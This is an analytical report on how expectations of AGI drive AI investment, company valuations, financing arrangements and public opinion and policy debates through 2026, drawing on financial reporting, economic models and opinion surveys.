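Sociologists noticed this process in other technologies long before the current excitement about AI. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente argue that expectations help to create the future as well as describe it. Expectations attract investors, give researchers a shared direction and help people in different organisations coordinate. Van Lente had earlier described how promises can become requirements. If an engineer says that chips could be twice as powerful in two years, and customers and rivals start planning for it, the engineer's company has to produce those chips or fall behind.

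Moore's law is an earlier example of a forecast that shaped investment. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip companies used the forecast as a timetable, and each invested heavily because it expected its rivals to keep up. The forecast stayed roughly true for decades, partly because the industry believed it.

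Chips improved partly because the industry expected them to, but also because physics allowed smaller transistors. Around 2000, several carmakers promised that hydrogen cars would soon be on sale in large numbers. Like the chipmakers, they invested heavily, but most drivers who gave up petrol bought battery cars. Spending more on AI has clearly produced better models so far, but nobody knows whether it can also supply whatever current models lack.

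Belsunces Gonçalves links the "deep hype" around AGI to venture capital, which funds young companies that may fail or grow enormously. He calls this funding speculative in four ways. Venture capitalists imagine markets that don't exist yet, fund companies that make no profit, bet on technologies nobody has built, and claim that their investments will protect humanity's future. The last claim is unusual in finance, and someone who thinks AGI could save humanity may see a very risky investment as a duty.

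He also draws on later work by van Lente and colleagues, which found that a technology with broad or vague uses attracts more kinds of hope and recovers more easily from disappointment. A company with one drug is in serious trouble if the drug fails its trial. But if an AI company's tutoring app disappoints, investors can move their hopes to its coding agent and still believe in AGI.

This helps to explain why belief in AGI has lasted, but Belsunces Gonçalves bases his argument on theory and public statements by AGI's promoters, and does not measure how much money those statements attracted. Investors in 2026 also had more solid evidence to consider, because AI companies had begun to earn a lot of money.

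### Spending by the largest companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do much of the building. Their capital expenditure, the money they spend on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, came to more than $210 billion between July and September 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that this was 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies also raised their forecasts for the whole year:

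| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July one, but only because other companies were late in supplying capacity. The total is even larger when it includes finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like buying on credit. On that measure, the data company FactSet estimated in July that the biggest cloud companies would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

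Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's total, for example, also includes warehouses. Fitzgerald gives no total for 2027, only early hints from the companies.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic's leases and other contracts commit it to spending $900 billion on data centres and computing power, $70 billion of it in the first year. These sums can't simply be added to those in the table, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies listed there.

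### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and are worth

OpenAI and Anthropic are both growing very quickly, but OpenAI is losing much more money. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives these figures for July to September 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50 per cent | About 47 per cent |
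| Adjusted operating margin | −109 per cent | 15 per cent |

Even by the adjusted margin, which leaves out some costs, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales.

Anthropic also lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, mostly because investors had grown more enthusiastic about the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and accountants count that increase as a loss.

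Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest IPO ever. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At the end of its first day of trading, on 19 November, it was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

OpenAI has had more trouble. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and reports of its planned flotation often used that valuation, rounded to about $850 billion (TMTPost's *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年*). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company had filed confidentially for a flotation.

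In September OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few were interested, so it cut the target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion by the start of December, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). One financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company has moved its flotation to the first half of 2027.

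### What a valuation implies about AGI

Investors can pay these prices without thinking that AGI is likely. Suppose that a company would be worth $6 trillion today if AGI were certain to come and $300 billion if it were certain not to. If p is the probability of AGI, a fair price is:

price = p × $6,000 billion + (1 − p) × $300 billion

Solving for p gives:

p = (price − 300) / (6,000 − 300)

At OpenAI's March valuation of roughly $850 billion, p is 550/5,700, or about 10 per cent. At $1,250 billion it is about 17 per cent. An investor at either price could think that AGI will probably never come and still find the shares worth buying, just as an oil company may drill a well that has a one-in-six chance of finding oil.

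The two values are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the company would be worth $20 trillion with AGI, a price of $1,250 billion implies that investors see only about a 5 per cent chance of AGI. If it would be worth $1,250 billion without AGI, the same price implies that they see no chance of it. A rising share price therefore doesn't prove that investors have become more confident about AGI, because they may only have noticed that more customers are paying.

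### Present demand and hopes for the future

A comparison with Microsoft gives a rough estimate of how much of these valuations is based on present business. In November 2026 Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion, or about ten times its yearly revenue. OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $50 billion a year at the end of September, so at Microsoft's ratio it would be worth about $520 billion. The remaining 58 per cent of its $1.25 trillion valuation depends on growth. By the same calculation, Anthropic's present business would be worth about $710 billion, and the remaining 59 per cent of its value on the first day of trading depends on growth.

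This probably understates the role of hope, because Microsoft makes large profits and OpenAI makes large losses. But investors can hope for growth without expecting AGI. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators that work on tasks for weeks. Those agents would have to be far more reliable than today's, but they would not need every ability of the human mind, so someone could buy the shares expecting only excellent office software.

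Present demand also explains part of the spending on data centres. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, describes strong growth at both companies' cloud businesses, which rent computing power to others. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also found that demand and spending were very high. Companies that cannot get enough capacity for their current customers would build more even if they thought AGI would never arrive.

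The longest commitments are harder to justify in this way. Anthropic's $900 billion commitment is more than 13 times what it would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. It doesn't have to pay the whole sum at once, but it can afford it only if revenue keeps growing fast. The commitment is more striking because Amodei was earlier cautious about buying too much computing power.

The four large companies face a slower version of the same problem. If they spend $730 billion every year on assets that last six years on average, the first year's assets would lose about $122 billion in value each year. After six years, the total loss would reach $730 billion a year, and customers would have to pay at least that much, plus the cost of electricity and staff. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of less than $120 billion a year. This comparison exaggerates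 the gap because the large companies have many other customers and use AI in their own products, but they still need demand to grow several times over.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some AI companies are funded by the firms that sell them chips and computing power. For example, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In September 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips.

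Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and a $6 billion profit, although no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares. If the developer does well, the shares may be worth much more than $10 billion. If it fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and one of its best customers.

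When a chipmaker funds a developer that buys its chips, its sales become weaker evidence of demand, since some of the money was its own. This is not necessarily dishonest, because the chips are real and the developer uses them to serve paying customers. But similar financing went badly for the American company Lucent, which lent billions of dollars to telephone companies to buy its equipment and lost much of it when many of them went bankrupt after 2000.

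Microsoft depends on OpenAI both as a large shareholder and as a supplier. It made $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). OpenAI earned about as much from all its customers that quarter, so it needed investors' money for most of its other costs. It plans to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, highlights how much Microsoft would lose if OpenAI ran out of funds.

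### Whether it is a bubble

In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its future earnings can justify, often because they expect to sell it to someone else for even more. Central banks started to warn about AI shares well before Anthropic's flotation. In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the share prices of technology companies focused on AI looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. That month Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared share prices to those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. The IMF estimated in January 2026 that even a moderate fall in AI shares could cut world economic growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

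The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, was less worried about the banking system. He said in October 2025 that companies were not paying for the AI boom with debt, so a crash would hurt shareholders but probably not spread to banks. This is less reassuring now. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside investors and lenders. By November 2026 lenders feared that AI companies had borrowed too much, Ortutay reports, and several technology companies had cancelled plans to sell shares.

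Revenue is the best evidence against a bubble. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it was in the same months of 2025, whereas many internet companies of the 1990s had hardly any sales. Telephone companies in the 1990s also laid cables that nobody used for a long time, but cloud companies in 2026 have customers waiting.

The evidence for a bubble is that growth may not continue and that costs have also risen. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 47 per cent between the second and third. OpenAI's adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion even as its sales jumped. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October OpenAI gave an annualised revenue figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier.

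A company can lose money for years and still repay its investors, as Amazon did. Share prices are weak evidence of whether AGI is possible. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 per cent after the internet boom ended, yet online shopping still changed how people buy things. AGI could arrive as soon as investors expect and still ruin many of them if competition pushed the price of AI down to what it costs to run.

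A crash in AI investment could delay AGI. Companies would find it harder to raise money, so they would build fewer data centres and run fewer experiments. Progress would slow, which would make investors more doubtful. People often compare AI investment to investment in railways, whose tracks remained useful long after the first investors had lost their money. AI companies would leave behind buildings and power lines, but their chips would be out of date within a few years.

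### The interest-rate test

Share prices mix up many hopes, so some economists have looked for expectations of AGI in interest rates instead. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish do this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which grew out of an online essay from January 2023. They start from a standard formula:

r ≈ ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation, and ρ measures how much people prefer to have things now rather than later. The variable g is the growth people expect in their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to a person as they get richer.

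A student who expects a high salary in five years has more reason to borrow today than to save. If everyone expects to be much richer soon, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so interest rates rise. With impatience of 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the formula gives a real rate of 3 per cent. If people were sure of 10 per cent growth, the rate would be 11 per cent.

Chow and colleagues point out that fear of AGI should have a similar effect, because someone who thinks a machine will soon kill everyone also has little reason to save. High real rates could therefore reflect either great hope or great fear, but low rates suggest that savers feel neither. In late 2025, inflation-protected 30-year American government bonds paid about 2.5 per cent a year, which is close to what the formula gives for ordinary growth and far below 11 per cent.

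The test is weaker when people are unsure. A bond that pays a fixed sum in 30 years is worth most to its owner if growth stays slow, because the owner will then be poorer and need the money more. The slow outcome therefore counts for more in the bond's price. Suppose that people give a 10 per cent chance to growth of 10 per cent a year for 30 years and a 90 per cent chance to growth of 2 per cent. With γ at 1, the value of a dollar paid in 30 years, before allowing for impatience, is:

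0.9 × 1.02⁻³⁰ + 0.1 × 1.10⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.50

That is the same value as if growth were certain to be 2.3 per cent, so the real rate is 3.3 per cent once impatience is added. Other beliefs give these results:

| Chance that growth will be 10 per cent a year | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.0 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 8.7 per cent |
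| 100 per cent | 11.0 per cent |

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a whole do not think explosive growth is close to certain, but investors might still give it a 10 per cent chance. AI companies can have high share prices while interest rates remain ordinary, because a small chance of an enormous gain matters a great deal to shareholders but very little to bondholders.

Economists have raised other objections to the test. Rates also depend on how many people save for retirement and how much governments borrow, and the link between growth and real rates in past data is not very strong. The formula also treats everyone as one average person. If a few people own the machines and everyone else fears losing their job, most people may save more, which would push rates down. AGI could also arrive without 10 per cent growth, as the economists who study bottlenecks expect.

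Savers may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks so can profit by betting that interest rates will rise. But the bet could lose money for years before paying off, and someone who expects human extinction would have no use for the winnings.

Borrowing became more expensive in 2026, which Ortutay attributes partly to fear of inflation and partly to the AI industry's need for cash. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise the real interest rate, whereas higher expected inflation does not. Expectations of AGI may therefore be starting to affect interest rates through companies' spending, even if ordinary savers have not changed their plans.

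### How markets react to new models

A new AI model gives investors fresh information, so researchers can compare prices before and after its release. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors more confident of very fast growth.

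In a simple model of savers like the one behind the interest-rate test, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, less likely. It seems odd that better AI would have that effect. One possible reason is that prices react only to surprises, so even a very good model could disappoint investors who had expected more.

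There were only a few releases in those two years, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks. The study also ends before AI solved any famous mathematical problems, so it can't show how investors reacted to the advances of 2026.

Share prices have reacted more clearly, but the reaction is weak evidence about AGI. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang found in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023) that, in the period after ChatGPT's release, companies whose employees did work that AI could help with or replace gained about 0.4 per cent a day more than other companies. Investors apparently expected these companies to save on labour, which doesn't require AGI.

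In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train. The news made capable AI look easier to build, which should have made AGI seem closer. But investors were thinking about how many chips Nvidia would sell. Share prices alone are therefore not enough to measure belief in AGI, because they also depend on expected sales.

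### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, one of the largest in the industry, depended partly on the meaning of "AGI". Microsoft first invested in 2019, with $1 billion. Their agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and left OpenAI's non-profit board to decide when the company had reached it. The exclusion was meant to keep such a powerful technology from belonging to one commercial partner.

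The clause gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. In 2023, the two companies agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had developed systems that could generate $100 billion in profit, according to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. That sum was roughly the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors.

A sum of money is easier to check than a claim about intelligence. But under this test, a system only had to be capable of generating the profits, so the companies could still have argued about a forecast. Based on its 2026 results, OpenAI was a long way from making any profit.

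In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's reorganisation, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first, but OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed.

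Two months later they removed the clause. Under the terms announced on 27 April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the payments now have an undisclosed upper limit (*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can sell its models through rival cloud services. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says Microsoft will now profit mainly as a shareholder.

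The timing mattered because about four months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Brockman welcomed people to the "AGI era". Under the October terms, a panel of experts might have had to decide whether the model was AGI. Its verdict could have been worth about $2 billion a quarter to OpenAI, or 20 per cent of $10 billion in revenue. The panel would have had to choose among definitions that classified the same model differently, and the losing company might well have gone to court.

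OpenAI's plan to go public was probably another reason to remove the clause. Buyers of its shares can estimate the cost of payments that stop in 2030, but could hardly do so if the payments stopped whenever a panel decided that a machine was an AGI.

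## How expectations of AGI shape public debate and policy

Belief in AGI also affects people who haven't invested in AI companies, because it influences what journalists write about and what governments prepare for. In the early 2000s only a few researchers talked about AGI, and their colleagues thought they were odd. By 2025 newspaper columnists were telling readers that it was about to arrive. In November 2026 the British prime minister and a Chinese Communist Party journal both warned about AI that could escape human control.

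### Journalists and the AGI story

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined 30 years of New York Times articles. They found that discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009, well before ChatGPT, and was consistently more hopeful than fearful, although worries about losing control of AI also became more common. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied British news coverage of AI. They found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about companies' products, plans or announcements, and that a third of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

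In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden's White House on AI. Klein said that people from AI laboratories and government, who expected AGI within two to three years, kept telling him, "It's really about to happen." Soon afterwards his colleague Kevin Roose wrote that most people did not understand how big the changes in AI were.

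In *Q&A* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review interview, the technology critic Max Read said that AGI has no accepted, measurable definition, and that people wrongly imagine a single moment when it wakes up, like Frankenstein's monster. He thought that journalists who say AGI is coming help AI companies raise money, and he wanted them to report on how bosses and politicians already use AI. Read did not call the technology weak, and he liked the comparison with the printing press.

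Klein's interview is a good example of the confusion Read complained about. Tech Policy Press lists the definitions of AGI that came up in it. The first was the ability to do anything a person could do behind a computer, only better. The next was "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and the last was systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Even a pocket calculator arguably fits the last definition, because it replaced people who did arithmetic for a living.

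The deadline for the forecast by Klein's sources falls between March 2027 and March 2028. Roose made a more careful forecast that AI companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Brockman came close to making that claim at Astra's launch in September 2026. But informed people disagreed about whether he was right, so Read was also right that there would be no moment when everyone agreed AGI had arrived.

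Some outlets covering the 2026 claims kept the distance from industry that Read had asked for. TechSpot noted in its headline on Huang's announcement that he was selling chips, and Information Age said in its headline on Astra that experts disagreed. Other outlets were less careful and compared two scores from different versions of the same test. These few articles can't show how the press as a whole reacted.

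### When the public expects AGI

Many Americans say very capable AI is only a few years away. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, of 2,000 adults surveyed in September and October 2025, 49 per cent expected "expert-level AI" within two years and 49 per cent expected "superhuman AI" within five. The institute, a campaign group, gave respondents short descriptions of both terms, which may have influenced their answers.

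This expectation is older than ChatGPT. An American survey published in January 2019, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, asked about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. On average, the public put the chance that such machines would exist within ten years at 54 per cent.

Experts are more cautious about AGI, at least on a demanding definition. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defining AGI as a system that beats 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every desk job, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if they did, a 25 per cent chance that they would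 do so by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

On a narrower question, however, the public expected slower progress than the experts. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2037 from the public, 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters. All three dates may be too late, because METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could do tasks of about three hours at that success rate. Reaching eight hours would take fewer than one and a half more doublings, or less than a year at the past rates METR has measured.

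The two surveys questioned different people, but the difference in wording probably affected the answers too. "Expert-level AI" may remind someone of a chatbot that already sounds like an expert, while a full day of programming sounds like a real job. Whether the public expects AGI sooner than experts do therefore depends partly on how pollsters describe it.

### Whether the public thinks AI will help

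Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys, using only those that recruited people at random because polls that anyone can join may be badly biased. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. The table shows four of them.

| Pollster, date and number of adults | Question | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
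| Pew, June 2026, 3,488 | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 52% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May 2026, 3,270 | Does AI do more good or more harm? | 9% | 39% |
| Annenberg, June and July 2026, 1,320 | How will AI affect the United States over the next decade? | 17% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026, 1,397 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your daily life? | 34% | 55% |

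Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent of people chose in Pew's survey and 52 per cent in Gallup's. This helps to explain why so few were positive in either.

ChatGPT seems to have changed these opinions more than the warnings and promises of the past two years have. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. That share rose to 52 per cent by the following summer and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15 to 10 per cent by that summer and is now 9 per cent.

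Other questions do show a recent change. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. It was 53 per cent in the poll released at the end of September, so OpenAI's talk of an AGI era that month had no visible effect.

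People are most hopeful about medicine. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, more than three times as many as expected a positive effect on the country. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that most Americans agree AI will alleviate suffering, although three-quarters think it can't make ethical decisions. Many people therefore expect some of the promised benefits but still think AI will make life worse overall, perhaps because they fear for their jobs. Pew found that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

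The British public is worried too. In King's College London's survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest. Nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women called AI positive for humanity. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (2026) found that the share of adults in Great Britain who disagree that AI will benefit them was at its highest since November 2023.

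This pessimism is not worldwide. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of people in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos questioned people online, so in poorer countries its sample was richer and more urban than the population.

### The same questions to experts and the public

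The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public several of its questions. For one, they rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
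| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Average rating of AI's importance by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The public was less hopeful than the experts and expected AI to matter less, which is some evidence against the idea that company leaders have persuaded ordinary people to believe in AGI. Experts and the public agreed closely about relationships, so experts are not simply more positive about everything.

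The institute's public panel is more hopeful than most Americans seem to be. On the panel, 42 per cent expected a good effect, compared with only 17 per cent in Annenberg's survey. Annenberg asked about ten years rather than 20, which may explain part of the difference. The institute also recruited largely from people who had taken part in earlier research, who may be unusually interested in technology.

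### Trust in AI companies

Most Americans do not trust the AI company leaders who make promises about AGI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent had a lot. People have more faith in outsiders. When the Future of Life Institute asked whom people would trust for guidance on AI safety, 69 per cent chose sources that included university and non-profit researchers and international bodies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

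CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults in May 2026 what AI companies were trying to achieve, and people could say yes to more than one aim. Seventy-one per cent said scientific and medical advances, and 78 per cent said more power for the companies themselves. These figures add up to 149 per cent, so at least 49 per cent must have said yes to both.

On a podcast in August 2026, Altman admitted that the AI industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining itself, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. He said that people building AI had talked about a "25% chance we're going to destroy the world" while racing ahead, or had predicted enormous job losses and hoped everyone would be okay.

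Altman was partly describing his rival Amodei, who had put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 per cent. But Altman himself had signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. His diagnosis is only partly convincing, because most people already know that AI may help medicine. Explaining the benefits again would not answer their main doubt about whether the companies will act in their interest.

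*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down in October. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

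AI risk may be becoming a partisan issue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of American liberals had this worry in 2023 and 61 per cent in September 2026. The share among conservatives hardly changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on restricting their construction. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported.

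These votes do not show whether people support AGI, because a family can hope that AI will cure cancer and still vote against a data centre next door. If the company built it 500 miles away, they would get the same drug without the noise or higher bills. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are well organised, so the results may exaggerate opposition elsewhere. However, Annenberg's national survey also found more opposition than support, with 49 per cent against a data centre in their area and 21 per cent in favour.

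The votes could still affect when AGI arrives. If enough towns reject data centers, companies will have to build them farther from existing power lines or in other countries, which takes time. Companies could also offer towns something more immediate than the promised benefits of AGI, such as lower electricity bills.

### The argument that AGI is a distraction

Some critics think talk of AGI does harm mainly by drawing attention away from existing AI. Mueller, who rejects the idea of a limitless machine with its own desires, thinks fear of such a machine leads governments to regulate the wrong thing. He would rather apply ordinary law to particular uses of AI, with courts deciding copyright disputes over training data and medical regulators overseeing AI that diagnoses patients.

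The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so large and vague takes priority over everything else. Schmidt's dismissal of AI's emissions is an example. The institute also says that the idea of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse to do nothing about present harms, and that the American government helped companies develop AI faster under both Biden and Trump.

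The argument is powerful because huge stakes can justify almost any policy when the probabilities are guesses. Suppose a rule would prevent $10 billion of harm but make AGI 0.1 percentage points less likely. If AGI is worth $100 trillion, the rule has an expected cost of $100 billion, so it seems foolish. But nobody can measure a change of 0.1 points, and AGI might also cause a $100 trillion disaster. If the rule made that disaster 0.2 points less likely, it would save an expected $200 billion.

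The institute's third concern is public money. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised military AI and was partly a response to fear of Japan. The institute says that everyone now regards the initiative as a failure. It didn't produce the machine intelligence it promised, but it funded early self-driving vehicles and parallel computers, which led to useful later work.

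The institute also suggests that governments might stop funding science if they expect AGI to make the discoveries. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, but it did not give AGI as the reason, so the proposal is weak evidence for the institute's concern.

### The case for preparing anyway

The best argument for preparing for AGI, even if it may not arrive, is that governments often prepare for events that may not happen. Towns build defences against serious floods that have only a 1 per cent chance of coming in any year. By the end of 2026, few informed people would put the chance of AGI within a decade that low. Many preparations would also help with present harms. Independent testing, for example, could detect both dangerous advice from a medical chatbot and a model's attempts to escape its developers' control.

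In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater worry.

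Polls are consistent with this result. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. But when respondents had to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment measured readers' worries just after they had seen a few headlines. It addresses the claim about public opinion better than the claim about governments, because a reader can easily worry about two things at once, while parliaments have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets. Only a study of laws and budgets could test the claim about governments.

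### AGI in government documents

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave one of the clearest official dates. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, she said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". When asked for evidence, the Commission pointed to statements by Amodei, Altman and Huang, and scientists then asked her to withdraw the remark. Those statements were a poor basis for a date because all three men had a commercial interest in AI. The forecast looks better after AI's results in mathematics in 2026, although "approach human reasoning" is vague enough to fit many outcomes. If AGI came late, a budget based on her date might leave too little money for older needs.

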